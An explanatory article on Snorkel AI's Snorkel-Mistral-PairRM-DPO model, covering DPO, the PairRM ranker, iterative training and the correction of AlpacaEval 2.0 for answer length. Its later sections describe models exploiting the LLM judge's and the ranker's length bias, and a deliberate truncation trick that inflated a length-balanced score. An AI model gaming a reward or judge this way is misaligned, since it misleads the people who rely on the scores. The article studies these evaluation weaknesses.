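# Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO and Snorkel AI's research on preference alignment

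## Background: training on preferences and testing with a model as judge

Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO is a language model with 7 billion parameters that the American data company Snorkel AI released in January 2024. Hoang Tran, Chris Glaze and Braden Hancock, who signed the Snorkel AI model card, started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an openly available chat model from the French company Mistral AI. They trained it further on its own answers, which a much smaller model called PairRM had sorted into better and worse. No person and no larger language model wrote or graded those answers. The release drew notice because of a leaderboard: on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well chat models follow instructions, Snorkel's entry came second, behind only OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. (That entry let PairRM pick the best of sixteen answers to each instruction. The model on its own came third.)

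### Snorkel and programmatic labelling

Snorkel AI's business is training data. According to its *About us* page, the company grew out of a research project that Alex Ratner, Chris Ré, Paroma Varma, Henry Ehrenberg and Braden Hancock began in the Stanford AI Lab in 2015. They turned the project into a company in 2019, according to *Snorkel AI*, Liu's (2023) profile for the investment firm Contrary.

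A machine-learning system may need tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples, and only experts can label examples such as medical images or scientific papers. Many developers therefore turn to weak supervision, which means training on labels from cheaper and less reliable sources. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presented a system for doing this. Experts write "labelling functions", short programs that look at one item and either return a label or abstain. In this approach, called programmatic labelling, an expert writes a rule once and a computer applies it to every item.

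In one of their examples, the task is to decide from a sentence in a medical text whether a chemical causes a disease. A simple labelling function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. If the word is there, the function returns "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Otherwise it abstains. This check can easily go wrong. For example, it would return "true" for "no study found that aspirin causes asthma".

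Snorkel compensates for inaccurate labelling rules by combining many of them. It runs every rule over the unlabelled data and estimates each one's accuracy from where the rules agree and disagree, without needing the correct labels. It then gives each item a probability for each label, and an ordinary classifier trains on those probabilities. In a user study by Ratner and colleagues, experts using Snorkel built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labelling, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than those trained on seven hours of hand labelling. Across several data sets, Snorkel's models performed on average within 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. These figures come from Snorkel's developers, and users still needed a small hand-labelled set for development and another for testing.

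Investors valued the resulting company at $1 billion in an August 2021 funding round, according to Fortune (2021). Fortune described the company's business as data labelling, such as helping financial firms tag documents with keywords. The company has since shifted towards serving AI developers. In September 2026 Snorkel AI (2026), by then calling itself a "frontier AI data lab", announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

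### From human comparisons to DPO

Labels for a chat model are harder to define than labels for a sentence about aspirin, because most prompts have no single right answer. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that these judgements are often easier to collect than expertly written answers. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

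The established way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good examples. The tuned model then writes pairs of answers, people mark the ones they prefer, and the developers train a reward model on the results. A reward model scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

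$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

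In the last step, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to score higher. The objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because otherwise the chat model could begin to produce kinds of answers that the reward model scores unreliably, or produce only a few high-scoring answers. The procedure works, but it is often unstable, and it requires training several models and generating text throughout.

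DPO, or direct preference optimization, removes the reinforcement-learning step. Rafailov and colleagues began from the same objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, whose best possible solution mathematicians can write down exactly. Rearranged, that solution expresses the reward in terms of the trained model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

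The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer the model could possibly give, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, and computing it requires no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(x,y_w) - \beta\, h(x,y_l)\big), \qquad h(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

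The symbols are as follows:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "winner" and "loser").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model.
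- $h(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer: positive if the model in training is more likely to give it than the reference model is, negative if less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the tie to the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from above.

Suppose, as an invented example, that partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in brackets is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$. The logistic function turns 0.3 into 0.574, and the negative logarithm of 0.574 gives a loss of about 0.55. At the start of training, when the two models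 are identical, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69, so a fairly large change in the model has reduced the loss only slightly. To reduce it to 0.1, the gap between the log-ratios would have to grow from 3 to about 22, which is why a small $\beta$ lets the model move far from the reference model.

Only the gap between the two log-ratios matters, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 would also give 0.55, even though the model would then have become *less* likely to write the chosen answer. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe this as a weakness of DPO in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, citing theory and experiments.

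In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding a dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still lists simpler code and steadier training as DPO's main advantages.

### PairRM, a ranker in place of people

The DPO loss requires a label showing which answer was preferred, and it works the same way whether a person or a program made the choice. Snorkel used PairRM to choose. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2024) report in *llm-blender 0.0.2*, the notes to their software package, that PairRM was released on 10 November 2023 and has 0.4 billion parameters. They trained it on a large set of human preferences and report that its agreement with people is close to GPT-4's. Human judgement therefore influenced Snorkel's model indirectly, through people who had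 compared other answers.

The design comes from an earlier ranker that Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built in *LLM-Blender* to choose among the outputs of eleven chat models. An ordinary reward model reads the prompt with one answer and scores that answer alone. Good models often produce answers that differ only slightly, and *LLM-Blender* argues that even people struggle to grade such answers without seeing them side by side. The ranker instead reads the prompt and two answers as one sequence and scores each answer. The difference between the two scores is its confidence that the first answer is better.

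The logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as it does for rewards. If PairRM gives one answer 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, which means a 69% chance that the first answer is better. The scores are meaningful only within the pair, since the same answer may score differently when compared with a different answer.

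This makes circular rankings possible. Under Bradley-Terry, every answer has one fixed reward, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. A ranker that scores each pair separately might put A above B by 1.0, B above C by 0.5 and C above A by 0.2. People's preferences can be circular too. Wu and colleagues cite a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky that found inconsistencies in human choices, and they consider the ability to represent such loops an advantage.

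Building preference pairs, though, requires choosing a best answer and a worst one. Jiang and colleagues tried several ways to do this. Counting wins leaves the three answers above tied at one each. A faster method compares the current best answer with each remaining one in turn, but it can pick any of the three, depending on the order of comparison. Adding up each answer's margins puts A first (+0.8), then C (−0.3), then B (−0.5), although B beat C head to head. This last method did best in their experiments, and they made it the default. Like counting wins, it is slower than comparing answers in turn because it compares every answer with every other. The order of two answers within the prompt can change the result, so the full method compares every pair in both orders, which takes 20 readings for five answers and 240 for sixteen.

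Snorkel used PairRM in place of the kind of specialised reward model it wanted to sell. In the post announcing the leaderboard result, Snorkel AI (2024) described "programmatic alignment", in which a customer's experts use programmatic labelling to train a reward model for their own field, and that model then picks the preference pairs for DPO. Because AlpacaEval tests general instructions, the team used an existing general reward model instead of training one. The company presented the result as showing the value of "a key component" of its technology. That is fair, but the team used no labelling functions, so the leaderboard position is no evidence about how well programmatic labelling works for preferences.

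### AlpacaEval 2.0

Asking people is the surest way to find out whether they like a chat model's answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same request and records their votes. Collecting votes this way costs too much to repeat after every training run. AlpacaEval is a cheap approximation that replaces the visitors with an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better.

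Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure. The test has 805 fixed instructions, which its developers chose to represent what people typed into the online demonstration of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. The model under test answers each instruction, and so does GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo then compares the two answers, in random order, and returns the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, in percent:

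$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

In this formula, $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the opponent or baseline (GPT-4 Turbo), $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to instruction $x$, and $f$ is the judge's probability. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, not the share of instructions the model wins. If the judge returned 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on three instructions, the tested model would score 50% while losing two of the three.

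GPT-4 Turbo automatically scores 50% because it is compared with itself, and the two scores in any comparison add up to 100%. If model $m$ scores 30% against $b$, for example, then $b$ scores 70% against $m$. GPT-4 Turbo led the leaderboard in January 2024 because no other model had passed 50%. Snorkel's entry came second with about 35%, so the judge still favoured GPT-4 Turbo by almost two to one.

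The judge was thus comparing each new system's answers with answers from its own model. Randomising the order of the answers removed one known source of bias. AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length or style, because the human raters they had studied showed preferences similar to the judge's. According to Dubois and colleagues, it became clear only after AlpacaEval came into use as a leaderboard that AI systems could exploit these preferences, including the one for long answers, far beyond what human raters would probably have rewarded.

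## How Snorkel trained the model and what tests of it found

### The training loop

Snorkel took its prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 requests from several older datasets. UltraFeedback also supplies answers from other language models, which Snorkel ignored. The model card, Snorkel AI's *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO*, sets out a loop of four steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to each of 20,000 prompts. In the first round, the current model is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.
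2. PairRM ranks the five answers to each prompt.
3. The top answer becomes the chosen one and the bottom answer the rejected one, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.
4. The updated model becomes the current model, and the loop starts again with a different 20,000 prompts.

Snorkel trained the model in three rounds, a procedure known as iterative DPO. The model wrote 300,000 answers in total, and 120,000 of them went into preference pairs.

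Hoang Tran, who led the work, explained some of the team's reasoning in Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024). In the team's earlier RLHF experiments, training had become unstable and the model was sometimes very repetitive. DPO avoided this and cost less. Training the model on its own answers meant the team didn't have to rely on larger models, and it could also reinforce useful habits that no one had planned. Tran gave the example of a model that happens to write "thank you" in one answer. If the ranker favours that answer, training makes the model write it more often.

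Here is how one prompt becomes a preference pair. Suppose the prompt is "How often should I water basil on a windowsill?" and the model writes five answers, A to E. Wu and colleagues, who reused Snorkel's set-up, score each answer by averaging its PairRM margins over all five answers, counting a margin of zero against itself:

$$s(y_i) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s(y_i, y_k)$$

Here $s(y_i, y_k)$ is PairRM's margin for answer $y_i$ over answer $y_k$. With invented margins, the result might look like this:

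| Answer | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a full guide, with a way to test the soil | 0 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +2.1 | **+0.80** |
| B: "When the soil feels dry" | −0.8 | 0 | +0.6 | −1.0 | +1.2 | **0.00** |
| C: general advice on houseplants | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0 | −1.3 | +0.9 | **−0.50** |
| D: two sentences, with the soil test | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 0 | +0.9 | **+0.72** |
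| E: "Once a month" | −2.1 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | **−1.02** |

A becomes the chosen answer and E the rejected one, and B, C and D are discarded. D beats every other answer head to head, including A, but A has the higher average because it beats E by so much. DPO doesn't use these margins, so it would treat the pair the same way if A had finished only slightly ahead of E.

Snorkel published the preference pairs but not a full list of settings. The model card omits the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the value of $\beta$ in the DPO loss. It also omits the sampling temperature, which controls how much the five answers differ from one another. Some of these settings can be recovered from the files for *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which include the stored arguments and log of a training run, presumably the last round.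 Such files do not normally record how a model sampled its answers before training.

### An outside ranker or the model's own judgement

Six days before Snorkel's announcement, researchers at Meta and New York University published a similar method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). They also trained a model on the best and worst of its own answers, but the model graded the answers itself. They started from Llama 2 70B, ten times the size of Snorkel's model, and first fine-tuned it on examples of both answering and grading. The model then wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each one out of five. Because its grades for the same answer varied, the researchers had it grade each answer three times and took the average.

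The raw win rate of Yuan and colleagues' model on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.94% before any DPO, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The model also got better at grading responses, as measured against human rankings, while a fixed ranker such as PairRM can't improve during training. Yuan and colleagues credit iterative DPO to a 2023 paper by Xu and others, which used a fixed external reward model, so Snorkel's loop applied a known method.

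In the card, Snorkel AI acknowledges the Meta work and explains why it preferred an external ranker. It says self-grading may suit general-purpose models, but in its experience most business uses need a reward model guided by experts in the field. The card includes no experiment on this point, and the release could not have tested it because PairRM is a general-purpose ranker. Snorkel's model gained more than Meta's, but the scores don't show which approach is better because the two projects also differed in starting model, prompts and number of rounds.

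A more general argument for an outside ranker is that it can reward a good answer even if the model would rarely give it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper from 2026, studies a simplified loop in which a model grades its own answers, and an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Each round of that loop therefore makes likely answers more likely.

### Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0

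Wu and colleagues list the following results for the starting model and Snorkel's release, each with and without best-of-16, in which PairRM picks one of sixteen answers at the time of use:

| System | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.72 | 17.11 | 1,676 |
| Starting model, best-of-16 | 17.94 | 22.45 | 1,529 |
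| Snorkel's release | 30.22 | 26.39 | 2,736 |
| Snorkel's release, best-of-16 | 34.86 | 29.97 | 2,616 |

Training doubled the raw win rate, a gain of 15.5 points, but it also made the answers 63% longer. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both models' answers had been equally long, rose by only 9.3 points.

Correcting for length reduced the gain by 6.2 points, or 40%, but this is only a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from longer answers. The correction lowered the release's score by 3.8 points and raised the starting model's by 2.4. It is a statistical adjustment, not a rerun with answers of equal length, and some of the longer answers may have been longer because they contained more useful material.

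The card makes clear that second place went to the best-of-16 entry, not to the model alone. But in its January announcement, Snorkel AI wrote that it had achieved second place "with only an open-source 7B parameter model" and did not mention best-of-16.

Best-of-16 also raised the length-controlled win rate of the starting model, which had no extra training, by 5.3 points, more than half the gain from three rounds of DPO. But training is done once, before release, whereas best-of-16 has to generate sixteen responses to every request.

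### Other tests of the released model

Wu and colleagues downloaded the release and ran it on other tests.

| Test | Scoring | Starting model | Snorkel's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 gives a grade from 1 to 10 | 7.51 | 7.58 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge compares two answers | 12.6 | 20.7 |
| GSM8K | Comparison with the correct answer | 41.93 | 36.77 |
| Average of six tests, including GSM8K | Comparison with correct answers | 65.74 | 66.31 |

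The improvement on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations with a follow-up question in each, is too small to mean much. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) reports a score of 7.64 for the same starting model, so two measurements of that model differ by more than the release's apparent improvement.

The gain on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, is much larger. But the test works like AlpacaEval, and the reported scores are not corrected for length. The gain therefore supports the AlpacaEval result but has the same main weakness.

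The other scores do not come from an LLM judge. The release solved about an eighth fewer of the math word problems in GSM8K than the starting model did. The six-test average does not show this drop because the other five scores rose by an average of 1.7 points. The drop is not surprising, because PairRM ranks answers by how much people would like them, and the loop marks one of the five answers to a problem as chosen even if all of them are wrong.

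The largest rise among the six, 4.0 points, came on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. He and colleagues name TruthfulQA as one of the sources of UltraFeedback's prompts. Unless those prompts were missing from Snorkel's copy, the model had been trained on some of the test's questions.

### Two attempts to repeat the run

Wu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO, with the same starting model, prompt collection, division into rounds and ranker as Snorkel. They chose their settings by how often PairRM preferred the resulting model's answers on prompts they had held back. A few months later, He and two colleagues did another run. Two of these three researchers had also worked on Wu's.

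| Run | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's release (three rounds) | 30.22 | 26.39 | 2,736 |
| Wu and colleagues, round 1 | 20.44 | 23.81 | 1,723 |
| Wu and colleagues, round 2 | 24.46 | 24.23 | 2,028 |
| Wu and colleagues, round 3 | 23.39 | 22.30 | 2,189 |
| He and colleagues, round 1 | 30.71 | 25.35 | 2,369 |
| He and colleagues, round 2 | 32.54 | 26.92 | 2,529 |
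| He and colleagues, round 3 | 37.64 | 29.95 | 2,736 |

In the first rerun, the third round made the model worse, and the final model scored 4.1 length-controlled points below Snorkel's release. The second rerun improved in every round and finished 3.6 points above Snorkel's release. One known difference is that He and colleagues kept versions of the model trained for as many as four passes over the data, but neither paper tests whether this explains the gap.

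Following the four steps on Snorkel's card produced final scores nearly eight points apart, so the unpublished settings matter a lot. The number of rounds may matter less than it seems, since the second rerun matched the release's raw win rate after one round.

As the second rerun's AlpacaEval score rose, its MT-Bench score also fell, from the starting model's 7.64 to 7.43 after three rounds. In the first rerun, the GSM8K score fell from 41.93 to 32.30, a bigger drop than in Snorkel's release. More training on PairRM's rankings can evidently raise one score while lowering others.

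### Did PairRM make the answers longer?

Snorkel's model card says that PairRM might share the AlpacaEval judge's bias towards long answers, and by April the company had stated outright that its reward model favoured them. According to He and colleagues, PairRM does tend to pick longer answers as winners, and the effect builds up because each round of training uses the output of the last.

The best-of-16 results suggest that PairRM doesn't simply favour length. Its picks were 9% shorter than a typical answer from the same model for the starting model, and 4% shorter for Snorkel's release. For a later family of models, which Wu and colleagues trained with a different loss, its picks were slightly longer than typical, by at most 46 characters on average.

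These findings could both be true. DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can push the model towards longer answers if the chosen ones are longer than the rejected ones, even if they are not especially long. PairRM may also behave differently on UltraFeedback's prompts than on AlpacaEval's. Comparing answer lengths in Snorkel's published pairs would show whether the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones.

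PairRM cannot fully explain the length of the answers, because the two reruns used the same ranker and loss, yet their final answers averaged 2,189 and 2,736 characters. Wu and colleagues also tried IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever-larger one. Its answers averaged 2,760 characters, and PairRM ranked its final model above the others, though the GPT-4 Turbo judge did not. They attribute this to IPO exploiting a length bias in PairRM. Most likely, PairRM encouraged longer answers to some degree, and the loss and settings determined how much longer they became.

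### What became of the recipe

Other teams soon trained on Snorkel's dataset with a different loss. The page for Contextual AI's *Contextual_KTO_Mistral_PairRM* lists the dataset, and the model uses KTO, a loss based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In March 2024 Contextual AI reported a raw win rate of 33.23%, second among the leaderboard's verified entries and three points above Snorkel's model without best-of-16.

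Wu and colleagues took over the whole set-up for their own method, SPPO (self-play preference optimization). Its loss addresses the weakness of DPO described earlier, that only the gap between the two answers counts. In its simplest form it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(b + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the chosen answer and $b$ is the same quantity for the rejected one. Take $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, and compare them with $a = -0.5$ and $b = -1.5$. The gap is 1 in both cases, so DPO assigns them the same loss. The SPPO loss is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, where the model has become less likely to write the chosen answer.

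After three rounds, SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.53%, with answers averaging 2,163 characters, about a fifth shorter than those of Snorkel's release. It also scored 42.68 on GSM8K, slightly above the starting model, so training on PairRM's rankings doesn't necessarily make a model worse at math. Whether SPPO beats DPO depends on which DPO run it is compared with. Its win rate is 6.2 points higher than that of the rerun in its own paper and 2.1 points higher than that of Snorkel's release, but 1.4 points lower than that of the later rerun.

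Researchers also used the ranking step without the rounds. According to *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024), the paper that introduced the SimPO method built a dataset by generating five answers per prompt and ranking them with PairRM. *Triple Preference Optimization* used that dataset in its own experiments.

### Later research on training in rounds

Theory gives a reason to expect both improvement and decline over several rounds. He and colleagues derived a limit on how far iterative DPO can remain from the best possible model. Leaving out logarithms and some other factors, it is

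$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\beta}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{N\beta^2}}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $N$ the number of pairs in each. The first term shrinks with every round. The second, which comes from having limited data, grows. The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, as PairRM's need not, and it measures the shortfall by the reward behind the labels. A model could therefore approach the optimum for its ranker without pleasing people any more than before.

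Experiments published in 2026 mostly favour repeated rounds of training. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization raised an older Mistral 7B chat model's length-controlled win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 6.77% to 18.44%. DPO on a fixed set of pairs reached only 7.05%. Wu and colleagues describe the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization as essentially iterative DPO. But the win rate against an older GPT-4 model fell after the second round, and with only one run, this could be a real plateau or noise.

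The reason the rounds help is less obvious. The usual explanation is that a model learns more from correcting its own current answers than from comparing old ones. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) looked for a further cause. They gave ordinary and iterative DPO the same initial preference pairs, labelled by a reward model that stood in for human judgement. The iterative version first trained a separate preference model on those pairs, then used it to rank new answers over three rounds. It consistently performed better, even though the preference model had no information about preferences beyond what the pairs contained.

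The separate preference model was more accurate on new answers than the preferences implicit in a DPO-trained model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this explains a substantial part of the advantage, and that fresh answers also contribute. They then trained a model in a single pass, using the preference model's probabilities as well as the chosen-or-rejected labels. This model performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train.

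Snorkel had an easier task than the one in that experiment, because PairRM had already learned from a large outside collection of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues expect iterative DPO to have an advantage in such cases, since the ranker brings in extra data. The single-pass result still suggests that a ranker like PairRM could be used with less compute by training on its margins, which Snorkel's loop discarded.

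## How AlpacaEval was corrected for answer length

### How much a longer answer was worth

Snorkel's training made its model's answers 63% longer, and AlpacaEval's judge tended to prefer long answers. Dubois and colleagues tested how much length could add to a score by having several models answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions three times: once as normal, once with a request for as much detail as possible, and once with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary.

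| Model | Raw win rate when told to be concise (%) | No extra request (%) | Told to give detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points. Claude 2.1's wordy answers scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo's terse ones. Part of the difference may be justified, since a very short answer can leave out things the reader wanted. But a leaderboard meant to rank models shouldn't depend this much on the wording of the prompt.

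In its model card, Snorkel AI had already listed longer answers among the possible reasons for the model's high rank, and suggested controlling response length in future work.

### Who asked for the change

In its April 2024 post, Snorkel AI said it had requested the leaderboard change by raising an issue on GitHub, which hosts AlpacaEval's code. It gave the change as the main reason its own model fell on the leaderboard. The record mostly supports this account, although others also asked for the change.

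AlpacaEval 2.0 came out on 3 January 2024, and Snorkel announced its result on 24 January. The next day, an X user who posts as Teortaxes proposed adjusting win rates by a function of answer length. Viet Hoang Tran Duong, who appears on Snorkel's pages as Hoang Tran, proposed a "length-balanced" win rate in issue 225 of the project's GitHub repository. In tatsu-lab's *Releases*, the change log kept by AlpacaEval's developers, his submission of the best-of-16 entry is number 215. GitHub numbers issues and submissions in a single sequence, so Duong raised the issue after submitting the entry. It is unclear whether he raised it before or after Teortaxes's post.

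Balázs Galambosi, an independent researcher, proposed a more elaborate adjustment in the same GitHub thread. Yann Dubois of the AlpacaEval team then analysed several options and added a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome. According to AlpacaEval's project notes, the leaderboard switched to the regression on 12 March. The paper describing it followed in April, with Galambosi as second author.

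In that paper, Dubois and colleagues thank Duong for suggesting length-balanced win rates. They separately thank the machine-learning community on Twitter for emphasising the need for length control. Snorkel therefore deserves credit for requesting a correction that was likely to hurt its own rank. But others also asked for one, and the AlpacaEval team chose a different method from the one Duong proposed.

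### Two ways to correct a win rate

The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the tested model's answer is longer than GPT-4 Turbo's and one for instructions where it is shorter. For example, if a model wins 38% of the time on 700 instructions where its answer is longer and 18% of the time on the other 105, its raw win rate is 35.4%, but its length-balanced win rate is 28% because both groups count equally.

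This score is easy to understand and compute, but it can be unstable. If a model writes the shorter answer on only ten instructions, those ten determine half its score.

The length-controlled win rate, the one AlpacaEval adopted, uses all the comparisons together. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

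Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. As before, $x$ is the instruction, $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers.

- The model term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the general difference in strength between the two models.
- In the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge's preference varies with length for this pair of models. The difference in length is divided by its standard deviation ("std"), a measure of how much it typically varies. The function $\tanh$ flattens large values, so each further increase in length has less effect.
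- In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ represents the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

The researchers then set the length term to zero, as if both answers had been equally long, and average the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

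In an invented comparison, the model term is −0.9, the length coefficient $\phi$ is 0.6, the standardised length difference is 1 and the instruction term is 0. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, the length term adds 0.46. The total is −0.44, which the logistic function converts to a prediction of 39%. Without the length term, the total would be −0.9 and the prediction 29%, so the length difference raised the prediction by ten points. Doubling the length difference would have raised it only from 39% to 42%.

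The developers estimate each instruction's difficulty once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change existing scores. As with the raw score, the baseline gets 50% against itself, and two opponents' scores add up to 100%.

### Which correction worked better

Dubois and colleagues compared both methods with the raw win rate and with a length-normalised win rate, which is the raw rate divided by a function of the average length difference.

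| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Points gained by cutting answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The first column shows how closely each ranking matches the one from people's votes on Chatbot Arena (1 is a perfect match). The second shows how much the scores vary, relative to their size, when models receive the concise and detailed prompts. Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%.

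The increase in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is somewhat uncertain. It was measured on 38 models, and the difference had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The lower sensitivity to verbosity prompts is stronger evidence that the correction works.

The last column comes from an attempt to cheat. The researchers took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for a system that mostly produces fragments, but the length-balanced win rate was over 44%.

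Suppose, for example, that 40 of the 805 answers are intact, slightly longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, and win 90% of the time, while the other 765 are fragments that always lose. The raw win rate is 4.5%. The length-balanced win rate is 45%, because the intact answers form one group, the fragments form the other, and the two groups count equally.

A simple regression has a similar weakness, since it can attribute the fragments' losses to their length. With no safeguard, the same trick raised the length-controlled win rate to 25.9%. The developers therefore added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length. This reduced the win rate achieved with the trick to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

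### What happened to Snorkel's rank

The correction rearranged the top of the leaderboard. These are some of the entries as they stood on 19 March 2024, with ranks worked out from the published scores and rank changes:

| Entry | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1 → 1 |
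| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | 7 → 2 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | 17 → 7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 29 → 9 |
| Snorkel, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 2 → 10 |
| Contextual AI's KTO model | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 3 → 11 |
| Yi-34B-Chat with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | 4 → 12 |

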